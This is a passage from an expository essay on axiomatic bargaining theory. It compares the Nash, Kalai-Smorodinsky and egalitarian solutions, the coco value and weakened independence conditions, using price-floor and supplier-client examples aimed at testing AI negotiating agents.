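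Individual monotonicity does not by itself require the price to rise when the seller imposes the floor. If she removes the floor, the buyer's opportunities improve and the seller's best result stays at 10, so the axiom requires only that the price not rise. A price of 105 in both cases satisfies the axiom. The price of 106.67 comes from combining the axiom with symmetry and scale invariance. An agent whose price stays at 105 in this test may therefore still satisfy individual monotonicity, and the tester needs a case like S and T to find out.

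The two rules respond to higher floors as follows.

| Lowest permitted price | Buyer's largest possible gain | Nash price | Kalai-Smorodinsky price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 105 | 105 |
| 102 | 8 | 105 | 105.56 |
| 105 | 5 | 105 | 106.67 |
| 107 | 3 | 107 | 107.69 |

Unlike the Nash rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule lets a seller gain from even a small floor. But in the example of the supplier and the client, the Nash rule gave the client a reason to hide a useful contract, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule did not. Parties can exploit either rule by editing the list of options, so a designer has to ask which kind of editing is more likely. If the agents themselves search for and propose contracts, the greater danger is that they will withhold some, which favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. If one side writes the template that both agents use, as large sellers often do, the Nash rule gives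 better protection.

### Equal gains and strong monotonicity

Individual monotonicity protects a party from losing when options are added only if the other party's best possible result stays the same. Removing the floor of 105 makes more deals possible, which lowers the Kalai-Smorodinsky price from 106.67 to 105, so the seller loses 1.67. The axiom permits this because the buyer's best possible result rises from 5 to 10.

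Strong monotonicity requires that neither party lose when the feasible set grows in any way and the disagreement point stays the same. Kalai (1977) introduced a family of rules with this property in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. Each rule fixes a ratio between the parties' gains in advance and picks the feasible agreement with the largest gains at that ratio. The egalitarian solution is the rule with a one-to-one ratio, so it picks the best feasible agreement that gives both parties equal gains.

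The egalitarian solution satisfies strong monotonicity because it always selects the last feasible point on the same line, along which both parties gain together. Adding deals can move that point further out but not back. The solution also satisfies IIA, because removing other deals doesn't change which point is last if that point is still available. The solution is (7.5, 7.5) in T and about (7.69, 7.69) in S, as with Kalai and Smorodinsky, and the price is 105 with or without a floor of 105.

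This rule is not scale invariant, as in the tariff example. If we count each unit of the buyer's gain as two, equal gains without any floor require p − 100 = 2(110 − p), so the price is 106.67.

This is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky price under a floor of 105, because the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the egalitarian solution with each party's gain measured as a share of the most it could get. The floor halves the buyer's maximum gain, so each unit of his gain counts for twice as much as before, and he needs fewer units for the shares to be equal. The egalitarian solution uses the same exchange rate between the parties' utilities in every problem, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution calculates a new rate for each feasible set. Recalculating the rate makes the solution independent of units but also sensitive to deals that nobody chooses.

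When two firms haggle over small sums, it is natural to treat a dollar gained by one as equal to a dollar gained by the other. That exchange rate is harder to defend when an agent for a household bargains with an agent for its bank, since a hundred dollars may matter a great deal to the household. Someone has to choose the rate before the agents start, and that choice largely determines the outcome.

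Requiring equal gains can also be inefficient. Suppose the floor is 107. Every permitted price then gives the seller at least 7 and the buyer at most 3, so no permitted price gives them equal gains. One response is to let the seller throw away 4 of her 7, leaving (3, 3). Kalai and Kalai instead describe the egalitarian solution as maximising the smaller gain. This also allows a price of 107 with nothing thrown away, because the smaller gain is 3 either way.

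The sensible choice between the two is surely (7, 3), but it breaks strong monotonicity, because removing the floor moves the agreement to (5, 5) and the seller loses 2. Every efficient deal gives the seller at least 7 under the floor of 107, but efficiency and symmetry give her 5 without a floor. Therefore no rule that is efficient and symmetric in all problems can satisfy strong monotonicity, and anyone who insists on it must sometimes accept waste. This seems a good reason to require strong monotonicity only where the parties can reach equal gains without waste.

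The link between monotonicity and equal gains also holds for more than two parties. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) extend the egalitarian idea to games in which any group of players can cooperate, and show that, given some other weak axioms, the egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones. A designer who wants to guarantee that adding possible agreements never hurts anyone will thus find it hard to avoid comparing the parties' utilities.

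The comparison need not come from an arbitrator's view of fairness. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargainers who try to commit to their demands. They can do so because conceding is costly, and how well they can commit depends on what they have demanded. As the cost of conceding becomes very high, the model predicts a single outcome, Kalai's solution. That solution depends on the units of utility, so the model needs an exchange rate, which presumably comes from the costs of conceding. Still, the model suggests that self-interested agents could arrive at a proportional split without being told to be fair.

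### New actions are different from new agreements

All of these axioms concern agreements, which take effect only if both sides consent. An agent may also gain a new action it can take alone. This can change what happens if the talks fail, and so move the disagreement point that the monotonicity axioms above hold fixed.

Suppose there is no floor, and the seller finds another buyer who will pay 104. She can now gain 4 without this deal, and the remaining surplus is 6. If the parties split that equally, she gets 7 and the price is 107. Suppose instead that she has no other buyer, but her agent can post false complaints that would cost the buyer 4 and cost her nothing. If the talks fail, she gets 0 and he gets −4. A trade would leave them 14 better off in total, and splitting that equally gives her 7 and him 3, so the price is again 107.

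Most people would regard the outside offer as a legitimate reason for a higher price and the false complaints as extortion, but a formula based only on payoffs can't distinguish between them.

The coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value, is a rule for bargaining when the parties have actions of this kind. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, define it for two players who can sign binding agreements and pay each other money. Let A and B be tables of the players' payoffs for every combination of actions. Then

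coco(A, B) = maxmax((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + minmax((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The first term comes from a game in which both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they pick the combination of actions with the highest average. The second term comes from a game in which each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. One player's gain is the other's loss, and the minmax value is the result each can guarantee against the other's best play. This second game only determines how much one player should pay the other, and the players don't actually play it.

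Kalai and Kalai illustrate the calculation with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between the airport, which has 80 customers, and the beach, which has 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If both choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

| Vendor 1 goes to | Vendor 2 goes to | Payoffs | Average | Half the difference, for vendor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40 |
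| Airport | Beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20 |
| Beach | Airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260 |
| Beach | Beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100 |

The highest average is 340, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport. In the competitive game, vendor 1 can guarantee 100 by going to the beach, and vendor 2 can hold him to 100 by going there too. The coco value is therefore (340 + 100, 340 − 100), or (440, 240). To reach it, vendor 1 goes to the beach, earns 600, and pays 160 to vendor 2 for staying at the airport.

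We get the same answer by treating the crowded beach, with payoffs of (300, 100), as the disagreement point. The best total is 680, which is 280 more than the vendors earn on the crowded beach, and each vendor receives half of the 280. If the vendors can pay each other freely, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give this equal split of the gain for a given disagreement point. The solutions can differ without side payments, when the vendors can only take turns at the beach or toss coins for it. From the same disagreement point, the Nash solution is then (420, 140) and the egalitarian solution is (360, 160).

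This explains why the rules gave different results for the price floor. A floor matters only when the seller can't return money to the buyer. If her agent may offer a rebate of 3 on a price of 108, the parties can still reach an effective price of 105, and the floor has no effect. Someone testing agents with a price floor should check whether the agents can lower the effective price in other ways, such as free delivery or a discount on the next order.

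### Why an extra action never hurts its owner

Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. When neither player has private information, there are five:

1. Efficiency: the players obtain the largest possible total.
2. Shift invariance: adding a fixed amount to a player's payoff in every outcome adds the same amount to that player's value.
3. Monotonicity in actions: removing one of a player's actions cannot increase that player's value.
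4. Payoff dominance: if a player gets more than the other in every outcome, that player's value is at least as large.
5. Invariance to redundant strategies: adding an action that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones makes no difference.

A sixth axiom, for settings with private information, is that a player cannot gain from knowing less. Monotonicity in actions resembles the monotonicity axioms for agreements, but it protects only the player who has the extra action. The other player may lose from that action, sometimes heavily.

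The case for this axiom comes from an example about two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, the one who waters gains 1 and the other gains 5. It seems fair for one to water and the other to pay 2, which leaves both with 3. Now suppose one neighbour's sprinkler breaks. If each does what they would do alone, the neighbour with the working sprinkler waters the lawn and gains 1, while the other gains 5. Each neighbour would then want to be the first to break their own sprinkler. The coco value removes this incentive by giving both of them 3 whether or not one sprinkler is broken.

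Kalai and Kalai concede that the answer depends on facts outside the payoff table. If the neighbour who can water owns the lawn and the other only likes looking at it, a demand for payment may seem unfair, and gains of 1 and 5 may be more reasonable. The payoffs are the same as in the example of the shared lawn and the broken sprinkler, so an agent that applied the coco value to every negotiation would demand payment in both cases.

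### The price of a threat

An extra action can only help its owner, so a party can benefit from gaining the ability to harm another. Suppose two parties have no dealings with each other, and one acquires an action that would reduce the other's payoff by 1,000 without changing its own. The best total is still 0, which they reach if the action isn't used. In the competitive game, the owner can guarantee half of the difference between 0 and −1,000, which is 500. The coco value is therefore (500, −500), meaning that the other party pays the owner 500 not to use the action.

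The same threat would produce an absurd result in the price negotiation. The seller's value would be 505 and the buyer's −495, with the buyer paying 605 for an item that he values at 110. The rule would still count the agreement as leaving him no worse off than no deal, because the comparison is with a loss of 1,000.

The size of the payment depends on what the threat costs to carry out. If it would cost the owner 400 to inflict the harm of 1,000, the competitive game is worth 300, so the payment falls to 300. If the cost is 1,000 or more, the owner gets nothing for the threat. Kalai and Kalai point out that this makes the coco value more sensitive to the cost of threats than a popular alternative, which calculates separately what each player can secure alone. In one of their examples, both players get 2 unless player 1 uses an action that cuts player 2's payoff to 0. The alternative gives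 player 1 a value of 3 however much this action costs. The coco value gives player 1 3 only when the action costs player 1 nothing, and 2 when it costs more than the damage it does.

Still, many harmful acts take little effort, especially for software that can send thousands of messages for almost nothing. The LessWrong series *Unifying Bargaining* introduces the coco value and looks for improvements to it. In the last part, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor warns that adopting the coco value as a rule would encourage everyone to invent ever nastier ways of hurting others, because they could collect the payments just by having them, without using them. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give axioms for a value that Nash, Shapley and Harsanyi developed and that covers any number of players. This value also counts a player's ability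 to threaten others as part of the worth of that player's position.

### Giving up monotonicity in actions

Diffractor gives up the axiom of monotonicity in actions. The argument starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver's car came without a steering wheel, through no choice of the driver's, a sensible opponent will swerve. If that driver has a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving, so the extra action makes the driver worse off.

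The proof for the coco value relies on the opposite assumption. It starts with a player whose only action is their best one in the competitive game, and shows that the opponent would give this player the coco value. When the player's other actions are added back, monotonicity implies that the player still gets at least as much. Diffractor objects to this last step, arguing that although we might pay someone who can't help harming us, it doesn't follow that we should pay someone who could easily choose not to.

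The proposed replacement changes the disagreement point, which is the outcome if talks fail. Under the coco value, each party chooses its fallback action for its effect on the bargain, so it may choose one it would regret if the talks failed. Diffractor instead requires the fallback to be a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each party and neither can do better by ignoring its recommendation while the other follows. The parties then maximise their total payoff and split the surplus over that fallback equally. A seller who would lose 400 by carrying out a threat has no reason to do so once the talks have failed, so the threat is not part of the fallback and earns her nothing.

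The replacement works less well on the original case. An owner whose harmful act costs nothing is indifferent between using it and leaving it alone, so both are equilibria, and the payment depends on which one the parties treat as the fallback. It is 0 if the fallback is peace and 500 if the fallback is harm, and lotteries between the two support any amount in between. A cost of just 1 removes the threat, whereas the coco value would still award 499.50.

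Diffractor lists this choice among many equilibria as one of two big unsolved problems. The other is that with more than two parties, we need to know what each group could achieve without the rest, which depends on whether the outsiders cooperate, fight or act separately. Diffractor offers the replacement as a promising direction and asks readers for better ones.

Dropping the axiom also brings back the sprinkler problem. When both sprinklers work, an equilibrium in which the neighbours toss a coin for who waters gives each of them an expected gain of 3. When one breaks, the only equilibrium is for the other neighbour to water, which gives that neighbour 1 and the owner of the broken sprinkler 5. The total is already as large as it can be, so there is no surplus to split. Breaking a sprinkler therefore raises its owner's expected gain from 3 to 5, which gives the owner a motive to break it.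 An agent's counterpart could exploit the same weakness by deleting its own ability to accept a low price. Whether such a commitment should benefit the side that makes it is a separate problem when both sides are programs.

A commenter on the post argues that if the fallback has to be something a party would really want to do, a party can profit by changing its preferences before the talks so that harming the other side becomes its best response. This is a more practical worry for an AI agent than for a person, because a developer can change what the agent pursues. The commenter adds that the coco value doesn't reward honest reporting of preferences either, so this problem doesn't settle which of the two is better. Another suggestion in the comments is to base the disagreement point on what actually happens when bargaining fails. If bargaining fails often enough to observe, this would expose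 threats that nobody carries out. It wouldn't work for parties that always reach agreement, since nobody sees what they would have done otherwise.

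## Weakened independence conditions

A rule that raises the price when a floor removes the buyer's best deals violates IIA, but it can still ignore the removal of unchosen deals unless that changes some particular fact about the negotiation, such as the most each party could have gained. Most of the weaker conditions in the literature do this with a reference point, a pair of numbers calculated from the bargaining problem. They require the agreement to stay the same only if the reference point does. IIA already has a reference point, the disagreement point, and the weaker conditions either add another or replace it.

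*“Irrelevant” Alternatives* (Roth, 1979) examines a kind of rule that does not depend on the units of utility but responds to changes in the feasible set that the Nash solution ignores. Weakened independence conditions matter most for rules of this kind. Without some such condition, an agent could excuse any shift by saying that the options had changed.

### Keeping the ideal point fixed

Roth proposed the best-known weaker condition in another paper of 1977, *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, calls it restricted IIA:

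If S ⊆ T, both problems have the same disagreement point and the same ideal point, and f(T) lies in S, then f(S) = f(T).

In the price example, a floor of 105 moves the ideal point from (10, 10) to (10, 5), so restricted IIA does not apply, and the price may stay at 105 or rise to the Kalai-Smorodinsky price of 106.67.

The condition does apply to some removals in the example of the supplier and the client. Their larger feasible set S had corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (10, 7) and (0, 10), and its Kalai-Smorodinsky solution was about (7.69, 7.69). Suppose S shrinks to the set with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (7.69, 7.69) and (0, 10). Each party can still get at most 10, so the ideal point is still (10, 10), and the old agreement is still available. The condition therefore requires agents that had settled on (7.69, 7.69) to stay there. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does stay there, because the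 line towards the ideal point is unchanged and (7.69, 7.69) is still the last feasible deal on it.

A pair of agents that follows the Nash solution would have settled on (10, 7) in S. The cut removes that deal, so neither IIA nor restricted IIA applies, and they also move to (7.69, 7.69). The cut therefore tests only the other pair, so a tester needs to know where the parties settled before the cut.

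Restricted IIA follows from IIA, since it is the same condition applied to fewer cases. For two parties, it also follows from efficiency and individual monotonicity. Suppose S is part of T, the two have the same ideal point, and f(T) is available in S. T is at least as favourable to each party as S, so individual monotonicity implies that neither party gets more in S than in T. If either got less, f(S) would be inefficient, because f(T) would be better for that party and no worse for the other. f(S) and f(T) are therefore the same agreement.

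The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions therefore differ on the price floor, but both satisfy restricted IIA. The condition is attractive to a tester mainly because neither theory can justify two agents' violation of it.

Restricted IIA still doesn't narrow the choice of rule much, because other rules satisfy it too. One that Rachmilevitch describes starts at the midpoint between the disagreement point and the ideal point, then raises both gains by equal amounts until it reaches an efficient deal. Under the floor of 105, the midpoint is (5, 2.5) and the resulting price is 106.25, between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky prices.

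*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) studies a weak form of IIA when feasible sets need not be convex and a rule may pick several deals at once. It shows that rules satisfying this condition and some standard axioms evaluate a deal by a weighted product of the parties' normalised utilities. The weights depend on the deal and come from a two-stage optimisation. The paper presents these rules as a bridge between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

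A rule could connect the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions by measuring each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could gain, and giving more weight to the smaller fraction. The best deal is the Nash solution if both weights are always one half, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if the smaller fraction gets all the weight. If the smaller fraction gets a weight of 0.6 and the larger 0.4, the price under the floor is 106.

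### Better outside options

Since both famous solutions satisfy restricted IIA, another axiom has to separate them. Rachmilevitch uses disagreement point monotonicity: if the feasible set stays the same and one party's payoff from no deal rises while the other's does not, the first party's payoff from the agreement must strictly rise. The axiom makes an exception where the ideal point is itself feasible, because then there is nothing to bargain over. Rachmilevitch proves that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies this axiom and restricted IIA together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. (For efficiency, the theorem needs only the weak form, which requires that no feasible deal is better for both parties.)

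To see why the Nash solution fails, suppose the supplier and the client have a feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (8, 6) and (0, 10). The Nash solution is (8, 6) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is about (6.67, 6.67). Now suppose the supplier finds better and better outside offers, which raise her payoff from no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves in her favour and reaches (8, 6) when that payoff is about 3.1. The Nash solution stays at (8, 6) throughout because it is at a sharp corner of the feasible set. Beyond that corner, the client would lose three times as much as the supplier gained, and an outside offer of 3.1 is too small to move the solution there.

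Rachmilevitch's proof does something similar to any rule that departs from Kalai-Smorodinsky:

1. Find a problem where the rule gives one party more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does.
2. Trim the feasible set to four corners, which are no deal, the rule's chosen deal and each party's best deal. By restricted IIA, the choice stays the same.
3. Raise the favoured party's payoff from no deal until the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution coincides with that choice. By disagreement point monotonicity, the rule must now give the party more than before.
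4. Trim the set again, to the corners of the new problem. After rescaling, it is symmetric, so the rule has to pick the same deal as in step 2. By restricted IIA, it must have picked that deal before the trimming too, which contradicts step 3.

The theorem depends on the word "strictly", because the Nash solution would also satisfy an axiom requiring only that a better outside option never hurts. But the strict version is hard to defend as a requirement on agents. If a contract is clearly better than its neighbours, two reasonable negotiators could well keep it when one of them gets a slightly better outside offer. A supplier whose outside options improve has a much stronger complaint if her agent then gets her a worse deal than if the deal stays the same.

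### Shrinking both parties' prospects in proportion

The name "restricted IIA" also belongs to a stronger condition. Dubra (2003), in *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, uses it for a version that Driesen (2012), in *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution*, distinguishes from Roth's. With the disagreement point set to zero, it is:

If S ⊆ T, the ideal point of S is a positive multiple of the ideal point of T, and f(T) lies in S, then f(S) = f(T).

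Suppose a marketplace permits only prices from 102 to 108. Each party's best possible gain falls from 10 to 8, which moves the ideal point from (10, 10) to (8, 8). Roth's condition does not apply because the ideal point has moved, but Dubra's does because both gains fall in the same proportion. An agreed price of 105 must therefore stay at 105. According to Driesen, Dubra argues that such a restriction preserves the parties' relative bargaining power, so they should reach the same agreement if it is still available.

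Dubra then drops symmetry. Efficiency, scale invariance, individual monotonicity and the proportional condition together characterise a family of asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. In each solution, the parties receive fractions of their best gains in a fixed ratio, unless one party reaches its maximum first, in which case the other takes whatever is left. If the ratio is two to one in the seller's favour, the price is 106.67 without a floor and 108 with a floor of 105.

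This result needs the stronger condition because Roth's version would allow many other rules. For example, a rule might set the buyer's fraction of his best gain equal to the square of the seller's fraction of hers. Without restrictions, the seller gets about 0.62 of her best gain and the buyer gets 0.38 of his, at a price of 106.18. When the marketplace permits only prices from 102 to 108, the same formula gives 105.80, although 106.18 is still allowed. This rule satisfies Roth's condition but fails Dubra's. Dubra's condition therefore rules out a real oddity, in which a restriction that affects both sides equally changes their relative shares.

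Dubra writes that the restricted condition overcomes the major criticisms of Nash's. It answers the complaint that IIA ignores what the parties can hope for, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about bargaining chips, because it requires only that each party's best result stay available. In the cut from S to the smaller set, the supplier loses a contract that would have given her 10 and the client 7. She can still get 10, but only if the client gets nothing. Restricted IIA treats the removal as irrelevant even though she has lost her strongest realistic demand.

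Some rules do respond to losses like this. Rachmilevitch cites the equal-area solution, which picks the deal where a straight line from the disagreement point divides the feasible set into two parts of equal area. In S, this gives (8.5, 7.45). If we remove the deals beyond that point on the supplier's side, leaving corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (8.5, 7.45) and (0, 10), the solution moves to about (7.98, 7.61). The supplier loses about half a unit even though the ideal point is unchanged and the old agreement is still feasible. Anyone who thinks every lost concession should count will find restricted IIA too strong. But they then need a complete and agreed description of the feasible set, since every deal contributes to the area.

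Driesen extends Dubra's condition to more than two parties. Suppose a restriction reduces the best results of everyone in a group in the same proportion and leaves everyone else's payoffs unchanged. If the old agreement is still available, it must stand. In a negotiation between a seller, a buyer and a carrier, this would cover a price restriction that falls equally on the seller and the buyer and doesn't change what the carrier receives. Together with individual monotonicity, efficiency, scale invariance and the requirement that everyone gains something, the condition characterises weighted versions of Imai's solution, which raises the smallest fraction first. The payoffs of those outside the group must stay the same because a restriction that changes what the carrier gets also changes the amount left for the other two, and even these solutions may then change their shares.

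### Deals that someone would refuse

A much weaker condition is independence of non-individually-rational alternatives, which covers deals that are worse for someone than no deal:

If S and T have the same disagreement point and contain the same deals that leave neither party worse off than no deal, then f(S) = f(T).

In the price example, these are the prices below 100 and above 110. One template might list prices from 90 to 120 and another from 90 to 130, but the prices both parties could accept are the same, so the agreement should be too.

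The Nash and egalitarian solutions satisfy this condition. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does too, because its ideal point leaves out such deals. If the ideal point were instead calculated from every listed price, the seller's best gain would be 20 with the first template and 30 with the second, while the buyer's would be 20 with both. Giving each side the same fraction of its best gain would then set the price at 105 with the first template and 106 with the second. The seller could keep raising the price by listing higher amounts that nobody would pay.

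This is the least controversial of the independence conditions, and a violation is strong evidence of a fault. If the buyer's value is known to be 110, a buyer's agent that concedes because the seller opened at 130 has reacted to a price its principal would refuse. If the agents don't know each other's values, however, a serious offer of 130 might be evidence about what the item is worth, and the agent can reasonably revise its estimate.

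### Removing deals on one side

William Thomson and Roger Myerson introduced the twisting condition in 1980. It limits the direction in which an agreement may move, rather than requiring it to stay put:

Let x = f(S), and let T have the same disagreement point as S. Suppose that, for some party, every deal in S but not in T gives that party more than x does, and every deal in T but not in S gives it less than x does. Then f(T) gives that party no more than x does.

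The name comes from a picture of the feasible set's edge turning around the agreed point, so that the set shrinks on one side of the point and grows on the other. If all the changes hurt a party's prospects, that party should not end up better off.

Suppose the parties would agree on 105 without a price floor. A floor of 102 removes only prices that the buyer prefers to 105. Twisting therefore allows the price to stay at 105 or rise, but not to fall to 103. IIA would require it to stay at 105, and restricted IIA would allow it to move either way.

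IIA implies twisting. Let R be the overlap of S and T. It contains x, so by IIA f(R) = x. T only adds deals to R, so by IIA the agreement in T is either x or one of the added deals, and every added deal gives the party less than x does.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates IIA but satisfies twisting. The changes cannot raise the disadvantaged party's best result or lower the other party's, so the line to the ideal point either stays the same or tilts towards the other party. If the disadvantaged party still gained, the new agreement would be better for both parties than x and would have been available from the start. This is impossible because x was efficient. The egalitarian solution satisfies twisting for a similar reason.

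A negotiating agent is often faulted only because its price moved after someone narrowed the options. The twisting condition separates moves that a reasonable theory might allow from those that look perverse. If a price floor lowers the agreed price, the buyer's agent has got a better deal from a weaker position, and the seller will want to know why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the floor revealing that the seller was desperate to sell, but the bargaining problem as stated doesn't include one.

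### Three conditions in place of IIA

Dagan, Volij and Winter use both of the last two conditions in a theorem in *A Characterization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*. They replace IIA in Nash's list of axioms with independence of non-individually-rational alternatives, twisting and disagreement point convexity. The Nash solution is again the only one that satisfies the whole list.

Disagreement point convexity limits how the solution can change when failing to reach a deal becomes less bad for both parties. Let x = f(S) when the disagreement point is d. If we move the disagreement point part of the way along the straight line from d to x, and keep S the same, the solution must still be x.

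We can think of disagreement point convexity as a condition on a negotiation in two stages. Suppose the agents first sign a provisional contract under which, if later talks fail, a coin toss will decide between the agreement they were heading for and no deal. The condition requires the later talks to end in the agreement they were originally heading for.

With a floor of 105, the Nash solution is (5, 5). The provisional contract moves the disagreement point to (2.5, 2.5), and the product of the remaining gains is still largest at (5, 5). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is initially (6.67, 3.33), so its provisional contract moves the disagreement point to (3.33, 1.67). From there the seller can gain at most 5 more and the buyer at most 3.33 more. Giving each the same fraction of that maximum gain leads to (6.33, 3.67), and the price falls from 106.67 to 106.33.

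The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies all of Nash's other axioms, as well as twisting and independence of deals that someone would refuse. Of the conditions listed here, it differs from Nash only on disagreement point convexity. Designers will find it more useful to consider that condition than to ask whether unchosen deals are "irrelevant". If agents will negotiate complicated contracts in stages, with fallback terms along the way, a rule whose result changes with each provisional contract gives both sides a reason to fight over the number of stages. If all the terms are settled in a single round, the condition matters much less in practice.

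### Irrelevant expansions

Thomson's independence of irrelevant expansions (1981) looks at additions rather than removals. It identifies some new deals that should make no difference, by drawing a straight line through the agreement:

For every S, there is a straight line through f(S) with two properties. S lies on or below the line, and f(T) = f(S) for every T that contains S, has the same disagreement point and also lies on or below the line.

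The line's slope is the exchange rate between the two parties' utilities at the agreement. Under a new deal below the line, one party's gain would be too small, at that rate, to make up for the other's loss.

Before the lawyer drafted the new contract, the Nash solution for the supplier and the client was (7.5, 7.5), so the line is u₁ + u₂ = 15. Adding a contract worth (9, 5) would not change the Nash solution, because its gains add up to 14 and it lies below the line. The lawyer's contract, worth (10, 7), lies above the line because its gains add up to 17, so the condition doesn't protect the client from losing when it is added. The condition only identifies which additions can cause such losses.

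With Nash's other axioms, this condition again leaves only the Nash solution, and the proof is shorter than the original. For any S, expanding S to the whole triangle below the line through f(S) doesn't change the solution. Any such triangle can be rescaled to make it symmetric, so its solution must be the midpoint of its sloping side. That midpoint is the deal in S with the largest product of gains. *A Note on Axiomatic Characterization of the Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Lahiri, 1994) extends the condition and the result to any finite number of players.

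The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails the condition. With a floor of 105, it picks (6.67, 3.33), and the only suitable line is the one through all the efficient prices. Removing the floor adds deals on or below that line, but the solution moves to (5, 5). The egalitarian solution satisfies the condition because a deal with larger equal gains would lie above the line.

### Replacing the disagreement point

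Roth's 1977 paper on independence also considered dropping the disagreement point as a reference point and using a different one. One candidate is the point of minimal expectations, which is the pair made of the least that each party could get from any efficient deal. The condition then becomes:

If S ⊆ T, the point of minimal expectations is the same in both problems, and f(T) lies in S, then f(S) = f(T).

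Nash's argument still holds, but the solution now maximises the product of the parties' gains over the new point. Without a floor, the least that either party could get from an efficient price is 0, so the price is 105. With a floor of 105, the seller's minimum rises to 5, while the buyer's stays at 0. The product (u₁ − 5)u₂ is largest at (7.5, 2.5), which is a price of 107.50. Agents reach the same price if they open at the ends of the permitted range and concede in equal steps. Splitting the range therefore has an axiomatic defence, but not everybody will accept it, because it treats the lowest permitted price as something the seller already has, when in fact she gets nothing unless the buyer agrees.

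None of the three main solutions satisfies this condition, because all of them depend on the value of no deal, which can change while the point of minimal expectations stays the same.

*A Class of Solution to Bargaining Problems* also generalises Nash's independence axiom, and finds that the generalised axiom and Nash's other three yield a class of new solutions. No rule that picks a single deal can satisfy the most general form of the axiom, so a rule has to be allowed to pick several.

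### The three solutions compared

| Condition | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Restricted IIA (same ideal point) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dubra's version (proportional ideal points) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of deals worse for someone than no deal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Twisting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disagreement point convexity | Yes | No | Yes |
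| Independence of irrelevant expansions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independence with minimal expectations as the only reference point | No | No | No |
| Disagreement point monotonicity (strict) | No | Yes | Yes, unless the party already gets its best result |

Here, the egalitarian solution means the version that keeps the parties' gains exactly equal, even if some possible gains go unused. Its main weakness is that it depends on the units used to measure utility, and none of these conditions tests for that.

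### Does the reference point decide what is fair?

Critics can object that these conditions only appear to settle anything. With a floor of 105, the price is 105 if the disagreement point is the only reference point and 107.50 if the point of minimal expectations is used instead, even though the other axioms are the same. People can therefore choose the reference point according to whether they think the floor should benefit the seller. That is a decision about fairness, and the word "independence" makes it seem neutral.

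Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, shows that even a change of description can have this effect. Nash's axioms lead to one result if we describe a negotiation as gains over no deal, and to another if we describe it as sacrifices from an ideal. Nalebuff looks for solutions that give the same answer under both descriptions, applying IIA only to sets where every deal is individually rational and none exceeds either party's ideal. With gains measured as fractions of the parties' best results, any such solution must lie between the deal with the largest total and the best deal with equal fractions. Under the floor of 105, these deals are at prices of 105 and 106.67. Requiring the same answer under both descriptions therefore rules out 107.50 but neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

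The objection seems right, but it also applies to IIA. Nash chose a reference point too, which amounts to the view that only what the parties can get without each other should affect the division. A weaker condition at least makes the choice explicit. It is also easier to argue about whether a buyer's best possible price should matter than about whether an outcome is fair in general.

The choice is also testable. If a developer says that the agreed price should depend only on the disagreement point and the ideal point, a tester can hold both fixed, remove other deals, and see whether the price moves. If it does, the agents have broken the developer's own standard, whatever anyone else thinks is fair. This test of restricted IIA can't show that the developer chose a good standard.

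However, relying on the ideal point makes the condition fragile. Suppose the agents can't use lotteries, and the marketplace forbids every price below 105 except 100. The buyer's best possible gain is then 10 again, so restricted IIA requires the price to stay at 105. If the marketplace also forbids 100, the price may rise to 106.67. A buyer's agent that understood this would try to keep 100 on the list, even though the seller has no reason to accept it.

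A designer could try to fix this by adding more reference points, such as the most each party could get from a deal that gives the other at least a quarter of its maximum. But each addition makes the condition apply to fewer removals. If the whole feasible set counted as a reference point, every removal would change it, so any behavior would satisfy the condition. The developer has to specify the reference points before the test, because someone who can add them afterwards will always find one that moved.

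## Bargaining over a finite list of contracts

Much of the theory so far relies on lotteries between deals to make the feasible set convex. Without lotteries, the feasible set for two agents choosing from a marketplace's contract templates is only a few separate points. Nash's proof then no longer works, and bargaining rules can let unchosen contracts affect the outcome in ways that would look like mistakes if one agent were choosing alone.

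### What fails without lotteries

Suppose the only contracts give the two parties gains of (40, 60) and (60, 40). Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, point out that no efficient rule can pick just one of these and treat the parties alike. A coin toss would give each party 50 on average, but it isn't on the list. A symmetric rule therefore has to allow both contracts, and the parties need another way to choose between them.

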